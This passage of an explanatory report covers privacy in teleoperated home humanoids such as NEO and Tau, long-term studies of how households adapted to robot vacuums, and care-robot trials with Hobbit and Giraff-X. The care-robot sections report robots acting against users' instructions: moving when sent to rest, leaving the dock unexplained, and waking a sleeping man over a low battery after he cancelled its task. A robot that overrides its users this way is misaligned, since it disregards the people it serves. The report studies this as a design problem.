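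In September 2026, a humanoid made by Figure succeeded at 56% of its tasks in 30 homes it had not seen before, according to company data reported in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026). It managed 67% at making beds but only 40% at tidying toys. Epoch AI, a research group, found that autonomous robots were not yet in commercial use for most household tasks. Until robots can do more of this work on their own, people with a humanoid at home will often have a stranger looking through its cameras.

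### A stranger at the controls

Remote operation helps with unspoken rules because the operator has lived in a home. A person can recognise a half-finished jigsaw and knows without a hint that guests don't wander into bedrooms, a rule the planners in *NormAct* mostly missed. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) argues that 1X should embrace remote operation and sell NEO as a body for remote workers, but that in return it should be open about when someone is steering.

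The same understanding makes it more serious for information to reach the operator than the software. The operator has to notice the father's letter in order to leave it alone, and may read the first line before looking away. A human cleaner might do the same, but the father can see the cleaner in the room, and cleaners do not usually film what they see.

Tau, a robot house-cleaning service in the Bay Area, trains its AI on video from customers' homes, and customers cannot decline. The robot has cameras on its head and both wrists, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Tau does not blur faces in the footage before training on it. One operator sees the live feed. Supervisors and support staff can look at the footage after a complaint or a safety problem, and the engineering team and outside contractors who store and process data also have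 access. Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. If the customer asks after the footage has been used for training, Tau will not use it again, but it cannot remove what the model has learned. Tau also keeps a written record of each job for seven years.

PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau's terms give the company a perpetual, worldwide licence to the data, and that robotics companies spend over $100 million a year on real-world training data. So Tau gets the footage partly in exchange for a cheap clean. The Gadgeteer (2026) concludes that, for anyone who objects to the filming, Tau's launch price of $30 an hour is "the entire trade".

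Tau argues that robots can learn to clean real homes only from work in real homes, and says it eventually wants to do without operators, which Koch expects around 2028 or 2029. Customers know about the filming when they book, and Tau says that it does not sell personal information or use facial recognition. This makes the exchange fair for someone who lives alone and expects no visitors, but it is less clearly fair to anyone else the cameras record.

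The company has also disabled the robot's microphones, so the operator can talk to the people in the home but cannot hear them. This keeps supper conversations private, but it makes other household rules harder to teach. The operator won't hear someone say "not that drawer", so residents have to give their rules in the booking before the visit and use gestures to correct the operator during it.

NEO, by contrast, listens for when someone is addressing it, which means processing at least some speech meant for other people, and it remembers past conversations. Its protections mainly restrict the operator. According to PC Gamer, operators cannot take control without the owner's approval, and the company can blur people so that the operator does not see them. These controls are in addition to the no-go zones.

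Bernt Børnich, the founder of 1X, told The Wall Street Journal that the company needs customers' data to improve NEO, and that anyone who buys the robot in 2026 is "okay with that social contract". But a statement in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, apparently from 1X, says that owners can always opt out of helping to improve the robot and that the company does not sell the data. Both can be true if opting out only stops 1X from training on the footage. An owner who opted out would still need an operator for any chore NEO had not learned, and the operator would have to see the room.

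### Guests, children and cleaners

The person who buys or books a robot agrees to these terms, but a dinner guest, the boy's friend who has come to play, and a woman who cleans the house every Tuesday do not.

| Control | Dinner guest | Visiting child | Tuesday cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner approves remote sessions (NEO) | Has no say | Has no say, and nor do his parents | May be alone with the robot when the owner approves |
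| Blurring people (NEO) | Hides the face but not what the guest says | Does not hide the name on his schoolbag | Does not hide that she comes on Tuesdays |
| Off-limits rooms (NEO and Tau) | Little help at the dinner table | Helps if the children play in a closed bedroom | Little help, since she works in every room |
| Deletion on request (Tau) | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer |

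Most of the controls let one person decide for everybody. That is reasonable for the owner's own letters, but the information a robot passes on is often about someone other than its owner. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, proposes as a principle that anyone who shares a space with an autonomous robot should be able to make informed decisions about their privacy, but none of the four controls lets a guest do this.

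Blurring is the only one of the four that works without the owner having to think of the guest, at least once it is on. But hiding a face from an operator protects the guest less than not recording it. The IAPP also warns that people can sometimes work out who is in an anonymised picture. Identifying a blurred figure is easier in a home than in a street of strangers. If one woman arrives with a mop at ten every Tuesday, a blurred figure with a mop at that time is obviously her.

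Off-limits rooms restrict where the robot goes but not what it sees, so a robot in the hall can film a bedroom through an open door. Tau keeps its robots out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer chooses otherwise, and customers can also mark single objects as off limits. Keeping robots out of these rooms is a good default because it protects people who never saw the booking page. However, Tau relies on the operator to follow instructions, whereas NEO's software is supposed to stop the robot from entering.

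Bell and colleagues recommend camera shutters and lights that show when a robot is recording. With a light, a dinner guest would at least know about the camera and could ask her host to turn the robot to the wall. But a cleaner might lose her job for complaining about a client's robot, and a child may not understand what the light means. It would be better for both of them if anyone in the room could stop the recording, and only the person who stopped it, or that person's parent, could restart it. In a home where the robot watches for falls, a visitor could turn that off by mistake, so the robot could keep a simple fall sensor running while the camera is off.

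### Fixed settings or learned norms?

Zhang and colleagues think fixed controls are inadequate for robots that draw inferences. A rule against filming in the bathroom, for example, does not stop a robot in the hall from counting how often the husband gets up at night and inferring that he is ill. They propose that robots learn each person's privacy norms through interaction and adapt to them, using contextual integrity as the framework. Their paper is a research agenda, so it does not show that such learning works.

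The number of possible flows is a point in its favour. Take four subjects (three residents and a guest), six recipients, eight types of information and three conditions, with the robot always as sender:

4 × 6 × 8 × 3 = 576 flows

Nobody will fill in a menu with 576 entries, and if the robot asked about one information flow a day, it would need 19 months to cover them all. It would have to generalise from fewer answers. If the husband doesn't want his wife to hear about the wine, he probably doesn't want her to hear about the whisky either, though he may not mind if she hears about the cake.

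But the robot can learn this only by collecting more information. If a husband says "Don't tell my wife about the wine," the robot has to store the instruction to obey it, and the instruction reveals more than the bottle does. Anyone who got hold of the robot's stored instructions would know what the family wants kept quiet. Even asking permission can give a secret away. If the robot asks the husband whether it may mention the bottle to his wife, she could overhear from the next room.

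The learning would also favour people who talk to the robot often. It might have hundreds of corrections from the husband and none from the Tuesday cleaner, and it should not assume that she shares his views. The robot's common sense is an unreliable substitute for her corrections, since models in the EAPrivacy tests often failed to pick out private objects. A learned norm is also hard to inspect, whereas anyone can check whether the study is marked off limits on the map.

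Wrongly sharing information is also harder to undo than wrongly withholding it. If the robot wrongly keeps quiet about the bottle, the wife may have to look for the wine, but she can't forget about it on request if the robot wrongly tells her. This suggests letting a robot learn to share less from a single hint, but to share more only when the person concerned has explicitly agreed. One frown from the husband would be enough to stop the robot from mentioning wine, but his good humour would never count as permission to start. Fixed settings would provide the minimum level of privacy, including for people the robot has never met, and the household would need to agree beforehand on exceptions for emergencies.

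## How have households and robot vacuums adapted to each other?

Households have used robot vacuums since the early 2000s, so these machines provide the longest record of robots in ordinary homes. Most early research was on the Roomba, which went on sale in 2002. The Roombas in those studies could not map a house. They crossed the floor in a partly random pattern and turned away when they hit something, so people had to do nearly all of the adapting.

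An influential 2006 field study of Roombas by Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo found that owners cleaned more, both on a plan and when they noticed dirt, according to *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010). But any new vacuum might have this effect. In a study published in 2007, Forlizzi gave six families either a Roomba or a stick vacuum with similar cleaning capacity, according to Live Science's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*. The stick vacuum changed little. Families with the Roomba cleaned more often and involved more family members, according to Experientia's *Ethnographic study of robotic products in the home*. Six families are too few to show how common such changes are.

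JaYoung Sung led three larger studies. Sung, Guo and colleagues interviewed enthusiasts for *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), and Sung, Grinter and colleagues surveyed a wider group of owners for *Housewives or Technophiles?* (2008). The third, *Domestic Robot Ecology*, followed households in Atlanta that had never owned a robotic appliance. Fink, Bauwens and colleagues ran a similar study in Switzerland for *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (2013).

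| Study | Participants | Duration | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forlizzi (2007) | 6 families | One year | Diaries, photos and check-ins |
| Sung and colleagues (2007) | 30 owners from an online forum | One interview each | Phone or email |
| Sung and colleagues (2008) | 379 owners | One questionnaire | Online survey |
| Sung and colleagues (2010) | 30 households in Atlanta | Six months | 149 home visits |
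| Fink and colleagues (2013) | 9 households in Switzerland | Six months | Home visits, 44 interviews and cleaning diaries |

### Rugs, cables and coffee tables

Of the 30 forum members, 27 had changed their homes for the robot, which owners call "Roombarization". Common changes included lifting cables and moving furniture. One person taped down a carpet's tassels before every run, another threw out a shag rug, and a third bought a new refrigerator with enough space underneath for the robot. But Sung and colleagues had chosen people who wrote fondly about their Roombas online. In the 2008 survey, whose respondents came mostly from the classified-ads site Craigslist, only 48% of owners had modified their homes.

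Households made some changes only once, such as putting a book under a lamp so that the robot could not get stuck on the lamp's base. They had to repeat others each time the robot cleaned, such as folding up the rugs. In Atlanta, robots broke a full-length mirror, damaged furniture and sucked up toys. Owners learned what to move, and they forgave these early accidents because they mistakenly thought the robot was still learning its way around.

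Some people were glad that the robot prompted them to tidy up. A 71-year-old woman in the Swiss study had kept stacks of magazines in her living room for more than two years. She felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them, so she put them away and was happy to have the space. Others saw no reason to change their habits for a vacuum cleaner. *Will Your Household Adopt Your New Robot?* (Bauwens and Fink, 2012) describes a woman from the same nine households who kept piles of books and her own sculptures on the floor. Other people liked to eat in the living room and leave their trays on the floor.

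Fink and colleagues found that people who lived alone could adapt their space to the robot more easily than larger households, where everyone had to agree to remove a troublesome carpet.

### When it runs and who runs it

Before they had a robot, owners in the 2008 survey mostly vacuumed at weekends, on Friday nights or on days when they worked at home. Afterwards, they also ran the robot while they were at work, the children were at school or people were asleep. The number who vacuumed daily rose from 22 to 37, and the number who vacuumed monthly or less fell from 46 to 22.

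Noise ruled out some of these times. One family in the Swiss study wanted to run the robot downstairs at night, when their small son could not play with it. It woke the parents upstairs, so they started it before going out for a walk instead. Some people had no good time to run the robot, because the noise annoyed them when they were home but they felt uneasy about it moving around while they were out.

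*Beyond Vacuuming* (Shiokawa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) more recently surveyed 50 owners in North America, Europe and Asia, and their habits look similar. Of these owners, 40% ran the robot daily and 46% ran it between 7 and 11 in the morning. None reported using it between 11 at night and 6 in the morning. This would fit a norm against noise at night, but the published results don't include owners' reasons. Most respondents worked from home at least part of the time, so the house was not necessarily empty during morning runs.

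Findings differ on whether robots change who cleans. In three Atlanta homes, children aged 9 to 12 became the main users and also emptied the bin and changed the filters. In the 2008 survey, 89 men who lived with other people said they were the robot's main user, and only 27 of them had been responsible for vacuuming before. The Swiss diaries show a smaller shift. Women did 75% of the ordinary vacuuming and 67% of the robot runs, while men did 14% and 23%. Fink and colleagues conclude that the robot did not profoundly change cleaning roles.

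The difference may come partly from the methods. The survey relied on men's own accounts of who was in charge of the robot, while the diaries recorded individual chores as people did them. But nine households are too few to rule out a larger change elsewhere.

Robots also created new chores. Most of the forum members cleaned the robot's brushes and bin nearly every time they used it, which took about 15 minutes. In one Swiss family, the father emptied the bin each evening so that the mother could run the robot the next day.

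### Who stopped using it?

After six months, three of the nine households in Switzerland had made the robot part of their cleaning routine, four used it occasionally and two had stopped. The number that stopped may be three, because Fink and colleagues count the 71-year-old woman as an occasional user but also report that she stopped completely after about three months. If two stopped, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of stopping is 6% to 55%.

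In one of the two homes that stopped using the robot, it could not cross the door sills. People who gave up on it also complained that they cleaned faster and better themselves, or that they did not fully trust a machine that moved so erratically. Before seeing the robot, these people had given it the highest average rating, 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the households that later adopted it. High expectations may have led to disappointment, though only 15 people gave usable ratings.

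Sung and colleagues describe two Atlanta households that stopped using their robot vacuums. In one, a man had said beforehand that he would rather not use a robot if he had to clear the floor for it. He did have to, and gave up after a few trials. The other household liked how well the robot cleaned but abandoned it after five months of frequent breakdowns.

Keeping a robot is weak evidence that it suits a home. In Switzerland, all four households that used their robot only occasionally said they would not buy one, but they all wanted to keep the one they had been given. How much people still have to vacuum by hand may be better evidence. In the 2008 survey, satisfaction was 4.96 out of 7 among owners who never had to and 3.63 among those who always did.

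### What maps, schedules and cameras change

Households in the early studies enforced their rules with whatever was at hand. Some in Atlanta blocked the robot's way with objects such as toy cars. One woman in the Swiss study did not want "something as artificial as a robot" in her painting room, and liked that her door sills made it easy to keep the robot in the kitchen. Some Roombas came with infrared barriers that stopped them from crossing a line, but one occasional user was unwilling to learn how to use the barriers.

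Many later models build a map by measuring distances to walls and furniture as they move. The owner can draw a box on this map in an app, and the robot plans its route as if the box had walls. Some also have a camera and software trained to recognise things like cables and socks, so the robot can steer around them. These cameras carry the risk of leaked pictures described earlier.

| What people did for early robots | Later function | What people still have to do |
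|---|---|---|
| Blocked the way with toys or furniture | No-go area | Draw the area, and redraw it when the room changes |
| Started the robot on the way out | Schedule | Cancel the run when someone is ill or asleep |
| Picked up cables and toys | Object recognition | Clean the patch of floor that the robot avoids |
| Folded up rugs | No-go area over the rug | Vacuum the rug by hand |

These functions let a robot follow stated rules, but somebody first has to turn each rule into a shape on a map or a time of day. "No vacuuming during the baby's nap" might become "run at ten". If the baby is asleep at that time on one day in ten, a robot that runs daily will break the rule about 36 times a year, even though it follows its schedule.

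People also do not always rely on the functions their robots have. Some of the Roombas in the 2008 survey already had a scheduler, but Sung and colleagues found no statistical link between having one and when people vacuumed. Older difficulties also remain despite automation. Schneiders, Kanstrup and Skov studied 24 people in homes with robot vacuums or lawnmowers for *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, and the physical environment and breakdowns were still among their main themes.

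### Other jobs for an idle robot

In the 2025 survey, a robot took an average of 1 hour 47 minutes to clean and 4 hours 13 minutes to charge. A robot that cleans once a day is idle for the other 18 hours. Shiokawa and colleagues asked 12 experts in human-robot and human-computer interaction what else it could do, and collected 104 ideas. Several would help a household keep its rules. For example, a robot could display a "do not disturb" sign outside a room during a video call, or keep pets out of certain rooms. Other ideas included reminders to take pills and security patrols.

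The experts also preferred a robot to ask permission before some tasks, especially sensitive ones, and to avoid interrupting meals and family rituals. They worried about privacy in bedrooms and bathrooms, and did not want to hand over every chore.

Some of these wishes conflict. A robot that checks the windows at night has to enter the bedroom to check the windows there. One expert wanted a robot to bring salt or pepper at dinner, which is welcome if someone has asked for it but might otherwise be an interruption others wanted to avoid. One mother in the Swiss study did not want the robot parked near the dining table when friends came over, because it looked "too much like work". The experts were also describing robots they imagined, and Shiokawa and colleagues warn that relying on professionals can miss what ordinary users need.

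### Did the robots respect these homes?

Early robot vacuums could not wait, ask or stay out of a room unless somebody arranged it, so the people who lived with them did most of the adapting.

One adopter in the Swiss study, a man who lived alone, put his coffee table on the sofa and moved his chairs every time he ran the robot, for the whole six months. If this took two minutes a day, it would add up to about 12 hours a year. He had previously vacuumed once a month, which would take six hours a year at half an hour each time. On these assumptions, he spent more time preparing for the robot than he had spent vacuuming, but his floor was clean every day and he was happy with the exchange.

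People also rearrange their homes for dishwashers and dogs, and nobody sees this as a lack of respect. Some forum members said that picking things up was the least they could do when the robot worked so hard. Rearranging a room to get a clean floor seems reasonable if the person who makes the effort also benefits and can stop at any time. It also helps if that person would keep the change without the robot, as the woman with the magazines probably would.

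The exchange is less fair when one person wants the robot and another has to adapt. One forum member was pleased that his children now picked up their toys before bed because they knew the robot would run early in the morning. The children may have been pleased too, but the study reports only what he said. If a child had to take apart a half-built train set every evening, that child would merely be coping, even if the household looked tidy and well adapted to the robot.

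Households can also refuse to adapt. The woman with books and sculptures on her floor kept her home as she liked it, so she got less help from the robot. Bauwens and Fink report that all three adopters in the Swiss study either had homes that suited the robot or had rearranged them. Rearranging a home might make a robot useful, or people might rearrange their homes only once they find the robot useful.

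### From discs to arms

The novelty of robots with arms will probably fade, as it did with robot vacuums. In Switzerland, most households were still fascinated by their vacuum after two weeks, but after two months the majority used it less and called it just another cleaning tool. Every Atlanta household at first expected to run its robot throughout the house. By the sixth month, people had typically settled on one room at a time, and one family ran theirs only in busy areas such as the kitchen and living room. A one- or two-week trial of a humanoid may therefore be a poor guide to how people will use it later.

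The ways people adapted their homes to robot vacuums carry over less well to robots with arms. A family can clear the floor for a vacuum, but it can't keep every cup, letter and pill bottle out of an arm's reach and still use them. A toy car in the doorway won't stop a robot that can pick it up. An arm could, however, save people some of the clearing up if the robot can tell where the toys go and whether the child has finished with them.

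A robot vacuum's mistakes are easier to spot than those of a robot that tidies. When a vacuum gets stuck under a chair, its owner can see what went wrong and move the chair. If a tidying robot misplaces a letter, the owner may not notice for weeks, so the trial and error that helped people adapt to vacuums would be slower and do more harm.

Arms may also raise expectations. When one family in the Swiss study switched on its Roomba, their eight-year-old daughter went up to her room because she had expected a robot with arms and a head. A high price may have a similar effect. Participants in Atlanta said that the potentially high cost of robots made them expect more reliable performance. The Roombas in the Swiss study cost about $400, while NEO costs at least $20,000. People who have paid that much for a humanoid may try harder to make it work, but they may also be less willing to move the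 furniture for it.

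## What happened when care robots moved into people's own homes?

Unlike a robot vacuum, a care robot goes looking for people. It comes into the room, starts a conversation and may phone the family if nobody answers. Household rules about quiet, privacy and closed doors therefore matter more for care robots than for vacuums, and long trials in real homes are the best evidence of how well care robots follow them.

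The trials are easy to misread because a robot can upset people in different ways. It may fail technically, for example by dropping a pair of glasses. It may work as designed but fail to defer, carrying on against the wishes of the person it serves. Or it may defer correctly, and the person thinks it has broken down.

### Three weeks with Hobbit

Hobbit is a wheeled robot 125 cm tall, with one arm, a tray, a touchscreen and two small screens for eyes. Its developers built it mainly to prevent and detect falls. It could also pick things up from the floor, give reminders, lead exercises and play music. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) gives the fullest account of its trials. Between April and August 2015, five Hobbits stayed with 18 people aged 75 to 90 in Austria, Greece and Sweden, for about three weeks each. All 18 lived alone, 16 were women, and all had fallen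 in the previous two years or worried about falling.

The researchers set no tasks and followed no script, so people could use any function at any time or ignore the robot. The trials lasted a combined 371 days. The main results cover 16 of the 18 households, because data were missing for the other two.

The team chose and altered homes to suit the robot. They turned down homes with stairs, free-roaming pets or carpets that had to stay. In the others, they took up carpets, moved cables and furniture, removed some mirrors and laid ramps over door sills.

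Before the trials, the project asked 113 other people, with an average age of 76, what they would want from a home robot. *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* (Vincze, Bajones and colleagues, 2016) reports their answers, and the table compares them with what happened in the homes.

| What people said beforehand | What happened in the homes |
|---|---|
| 72.6% wanted the robot to do what they asked | It also moved on its own, and users cancelled moves they did not understand |
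| 61.8% wanted it active at night | Users wanted it silent and dark at night |
| 96.4% wanted it to charge itself | It sometimes drove off to its charger while the user was playing a game on its screen |
| 85.7% would feel safe because it could call for help | Users said it did not make them feel safer |

The two groups were made up of different people, which may explain some of the contrast. The answers about the night may not conflict, since the question was about safety, and someone can want a robot to watch for falls at three in the morning without wanting its eyes to light up the bedroom. A robot could satisfy both wishes by staying dark and still until somebody needs it. The designers could not have learned this from the survey, because it included no question about what "active" should look like.

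### Every third hour

Hobbit's most intrusive feature was its patrol. After three hours without contact, it left its charger and drove through every room it was allowed to enter, turning in a full circle in each to look for the user. When it found her, it spoke to her and waited for a reply. If she did not reply, or it could not find her, it called out at full volume every five minutes for 15 minutes. Then it phoned a relative or another contact and played a recorded message. The developers chose three hours so that someone lying on the floor would get help before dehydration harmed her.

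On patrol, the robot treated silence as a possible emergency. A woman who was in the bath, or who did not feel like talking to a robot, would have to answer it to stop it from phoning her son. She could avoid this by pressing a button to say that she was going out or to bed, and for how long, but few people who live alone are used to announcing their plans.

*Implications of Doing Research on Socially Assistive Robots in Real Homes* (Frennert, Eftring and Östlund, 2017) looks more closely at seven of the 18 users, all Swedish women, through interviews, diaries and visits. Most said the robot's patrols and reminders worked only occasionally. This was because, as the robot's logs showed, the women often pressed "rest" when they had finished with the robot and wanted it to return to its charger. A separate command did only that. "Rest" also stopped the patrols and reminders, because it told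 the robot that the user was going out or to sleep.

The robot obeyed the button every time, but it did not do what the women wanted, which was to stay out of the way for a while and still remind them of their appointments. Better wheels or cameras would not have fixed this failure of deference. If the robot had asked, "No reminders until six, then?", the women could have corrected it on the first day.

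The women also could not switch Hobbit off, because restarting it required a member of the development team to recalibrate its cameras and arm. All seven wanted to be able to turn it off, and to be sure it would stay in its charger while they were out. Frennert and colleagues point out that a person alone at home may find it stressful to live with a machine that moves every third hour and that she can't turn off. This was also a design failure, because the women would have needed some way to refuse even a robot that understood them perfectly.

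The emergency system mostly failed for technical reasons. According to Bajones, the robots triggered 555 emergency alarms and the users triggered 94, none for a real emergency. The fall detector made mistakes, and the robots often registered people's arm movements during the exercises as the gesture for "help".

That is about one and a half false alarms for every day of the trials. If a person living alone needed help after a fall twice a year, the robots' false alarms would have outnumbered such falls by nearly 280 to one over the 371 days. If every alarm had reached a daughter's phone, she would soon have stopped answering, and the robot would have made her mother less safe.

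All the participants said that Hobbit did not make them feel safer at home. On a short questionnaire about falling, seven of the 16 were more worried a week after the trial than before it, six were unchanged and three were less worried, though differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Most still thought that having a robot patrol the home to check on them would be useful if it worked reliably.

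### Moves nobody had asked for

Users called the Hobbit robot with wireless buttons about 2,460 times, and about half of these calls were recorded as cancelled. That figure overstates the problem because it includes times when users gave a new command before the robot had finished the last one, as well as the robot's own interruptions.

Some cancellations came from confusion. When Hobbit left its charger by itself, users did not always know what it was about to do, so they stopped it and lost whatever help it was coming to give. Bajones recommends that a robot say why it is moving and what it is trying to do whenever it starts a task on its own. A message such as "I'm coming to remind you about the dentist" would let a person decide whether to stop the robot.

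Hobbit did not always stay put when told to. One participant complained that in the first week "he drove around although I've sent him to take a break". Another no longer felt safe and ended the trial after the robot had twice left its dock without any reason or explanation. Vincze and Bajones report in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes* that this was the only user who stopped. People also disliked Hobbit's frequent failure to detect objects, but nobody gave up the trial over that. They could see what had gone wrong when it missed a glasses case on the floor, but not why it had set off across the room.

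On about the eleventh day, the researchers changed Hobbit's manner without telling the users. Until then it had behaved like a device. Afterwards it used the person's name, stayed in the room for up to half an hour after a task, started more interactions and offered to return favours. For instance, it might say that it liked music and ask whether to play some.

People liked hearing Hobbit use their names. But the robot at first offered a favour after every interaction, and users soon found this very annoying. During the trials, the team reduced the offers until Hobbit made them after only three kinds of command. Hobbit couldn't learn from users' irritation that it should stop offering, so users had to complain to the researchers, who then changed the program.

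In the trials, Hobbit showed users a checklist before they went out, with items such as turning off the stove. Users suggested that the robot wait before accepting an "OK" to the checklist or a reminder, so that people would not press it out of habit without thinking about the stove.

By the end, ten of the 16 users had become more negative about emotions in dealings with robots, and two had become more positive. Bajones takes this as a sign that the trial caused insecurity and anxiety. The questionnaire's other two scales, on interacting with robots and on their influence in society, showed no clear change. In the interviews, though, many people talked about Hobbit with affection, and some missed it for a day. But one said, "He's interesting and amusing, but I don't want to live with him forever," and most were glad to put their carpets and furniture back.

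### A glasses case on the floor

Frennert and colleagues describe one of the Swedish women putting her glasses case on the floor for Hobbit to pick up. She called the robot, pressed the right icon, stood two metres away and pointed. About 45 seconds later, the robot said it had found the case and would move closer. It moved, looked down and said it could not detect an object. She shifted the case to where it seemed to be looking and waited another minute. Then she sent the robot back to its charger and picked up the case with her own gripper, a simple tool that most of the women already had.

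This failure was purely technical, and it was common. Over all the trials, the pick-up function worked fully on about one day in five. The women valued the idea of the function but hardly ever got to use it, so such episodes are not evidence that they did not want a robot handling their things.

The women soon went back to their old routines. When they were alone, they used their own televisions and computers, and they tried the robot every day or every few days because they thought the trial required it. They used it most when they had visitors to show it to. The observations and diaries show that the women used the robot more as trial participants than as part of their daily lives. A log of button presses would not have shown this, because it would include a demonstration for a grandchild as use of the robot.

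That role may also have made them kinder to the robot than a buyer would be. Twenty-eight people responded to advertisements or word of mouth, and the researchers chose seven of them, partly by how well their homes suited a robot. None of the seven thought she needed one herself. They saw themselves as speaking for people who were older, weaker or lonelier, and they still believed in future robots, however this one performed. Frennert and colleagues think a study needs at least two months for the novelty to wear off, but they see no point in extending one while the same faults recur every day.

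### Ten apartments in Milan and Badajoz

A later European project kept robots in homes for longer and required less of their users. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) reports on ten people averaging 75 years old, five in Milan and five in the Spanish city of Badajoz. Each had a Giraff-X, a screen on a wheeled base, for at least ten weeks between September 2019 and April 2020, for a combined total of 132 weeks. The robot found its user and spoke to them, usually to give a reminder, ask a question that tested their memory or ask them to step on a scale. Sensors in the rooms helped it estimate where the person was.

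The project had written rules about when the robot should leave people alone. Luperto, Monroy and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Social Assistive Robots, IoT, Virtual Communities and Smart Objects*, list them:

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| The person is in the bedroom or bathroom | Do not disturb |
| The person is out | Do not start a task |
| Night (9 in the evening to 8 in the morning) | Do not start a task |
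| Daytime | At most five approaches a day, at least an hour apart |
| The person has called for help or asked the robot to find something | Go at once, whatever the other rules say |

In the ten apartments, users asked for even shorter hours, so the robot approached them only between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m. No robots mapped or entered bathrooms, and users could keep them out of other rooms, such as the bedroom. Users could also turn the system off with a wireless button or stop the robot's motors with a switch on its body.

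These rules are the clearest case of successful deference in the home trials, but researchers, clinicians and users worked them out, and the robots' software only applied them. The bedroom rule also relied on a guess, since a person in the bedroom might be asleep or looking for a jumper. A wrong guess did little harm, because a reminder to step on the scale could wait.

When the robot reached someone, it said what it had come for and asked whether they wanted to do it now. People agreed about 88% of the time and put it off about 10%, and in the remaining 2% the robot could not make out an answer. But it recorded every "no" as "later" and arranged to come back, so people could delay a task more easily than they could refuse it altogether. A woman who never wanted to weigh herself could postpone the request, but could end it only by turning off the system or complaining to the staff.

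The project changed two of the robot's requests after users complained. At first, the robot asked users to weigh themselves before breakfast in their pyjamas. It could not tell whether they had already eaten or dressed, so it often asked for something they could no longer do. The team dropped the conditions and had it ask only for their weight. The robot also asked odd questions to get people talking, such as what the person next to them on the bus had been wearing. The team removed these after users reported that the robot had "gone insane". Clinicians considered the questions important, but nobody had made their purpose clear to users.

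The researchers analysed 1,539 approaches of the most common kinds. The robot completed 1,130, failed in 177 and did not carry out the other 232, often because the person was out or the system was offline. Luperto and colleagues count it as a good outcome when the robot detected that it should not go ahead. That is fair when someone had gone out or switched the system off, but the system could also be offline because the internet connection had failed, which had nothing to do with what the person was doing or wanted.

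The robots Luperto and colleagues studied spent about 98% of their time idle. The researchers think staying out of the way helped people accept the robots after the novelty wore off. The Hobbit robot, by contrast, went looking for its user whenever she left it alone for three hours.

### A false alarm at midnight

At midnight one night early in the trial, a microphone in a man's home in Milan mistook a sound for a call for help, and the robot set off to find him. It searched for half an hour but could not reach him, because he was asleep behind a closed bedroom door. Then a half-closed door trapped it in another room, and it called out for assistance. He woke, found it, cancelled the task and went back to bed. Two hours later it woke him again, because it was still stuck and its battery was low.

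The false call was a technical failure, and the robot was right to put a possible emergency ahead of the rule about nights. But when it woke him for the battery, it failed to defer to him. He had already told it that he did not need help, and it could have shut itself down when the battery ran low, as its software allowed, and waited until morning.

The project had tested how the robot handled false calls, users it could not reach and night-time operation, but only separately. Afterwards, the team adjusted the microphones to make false calls less likely and stopped the robots from moving at night except in an emergency. The night-time rule alone would not have prevented this incident, because the system had mistakenly detected an emergency.

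A few days later, the same man reported that the robot was standing motionless in the middle of a room. This time it was working correctly. He was standing in its way to keep an eye on it, and it was waiting for him to move. It looked broken because it did not tell him that it was waiting. Other users had the same trouble, but stepped aside once the technicians explained it.

He later contacted the team because he thought the robot was moving around while he was out, and he no longer felt safe leaving home. The records showed that he had come home after a day away and left again within minutes. His brief return had triggered a visit, and the robot was still moving when he came back. The rule against moving in an empty home had worked more or less as intended, but to him the robot seemed to be ignoring it.

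### Did remote supervision help?

Technicians could explain these incidents because the system recorded the robot's movements and the sensor readings and could replay them. Luperto and colleagues conclude that this remote supervision made people more willing to accept the robot. Their strongest example is the man in Milan, who stayed in the trial and afterwards gave the top mark to all five statements about feeling safe and comfortable as the robot moved around and approached him.

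His story makes the conclusion plausible, but the study cannot establish it, because all ten people had the supervision and there was no comparison group. A sympathetic phone call might have reassured him almost as well without the replay. Supervision also reduces privacy, because the records that show why a robot moved at midnight also show which room its owner was probably in and when he went out. The project did not store sound or video, and users could ask to see or delete their data, but a company selling such a robot might be less careful.

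The choice of participants also favours a good result. The researchers left four of the original 14 participants out of the analysis. Two in Spain had poor internet connections, and one of them dropped out. Managers at an assisted living facility in Italy turned off one resident's robot when the Covid-19 lockdown began. Another resident there, a 92-year-old man, seemed interested at first but kept his robot off for the whole trial.

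Leaving him out makes sense in a study of how well robots find their way around, but less sense in a study of acceptance, because he gave the clearest refusal of anyone, and the robot stayed off.

The ten people who remained gave a median rating of 5 out of 5 for feeling safe while the robot moved, but only 2 for the statement that its movement helped with everyday tasks, though the translations of that statement were ambiguous. A woman in Milan who spent the lockdown alone with her robot kept it for two months after the trial and said it had been a great support. She was happy to see it wandering around the house, a kind of help that a question about everyday tasks might miss.

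### The same system without a robot

The ten apartments were part of a larger pilot of the same system, called MoveCare. Of the 24 people who completed the pilot, 13 had the robot and the other 11 had the rest of the system, including the room sensors, a digital scale, and games and exercises on a tablet or television.

People with a robot used the other devices more, and much more often than the robot reminded them to, so the reminders alone don't explain the increase. But they felt less at ease with the system (a median of 4 out of 5, against 5 without the robot) and rated it harder to use (a median of 57.5 out of 100, against 72.5, where 68 is the usual pass mark).

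The researchers did not assign the robots at random. Some people agreed to take part only if no robot came into their home, and others went without because there were not enough robots. Those who took one may have been keener from the start, which could explain why they used the devices more. Keenness is a less likely explanation for their lower ratings, since keen people would be expected to give higher ones. The robot therefore probably made the system harder to live with, although 24 people are too few to say by how much.

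MoveCare also selected participants who suited the robot. It accepted people who were keen on technology, had no pets, rugs or stairs, and needed at most an hour of help a day. A robot that worked well for them might do much worse with someone who has a dog and a cluttered hall, or someone who dislikes gadgets but whose children insist on a robot.

### When people want to give the orders

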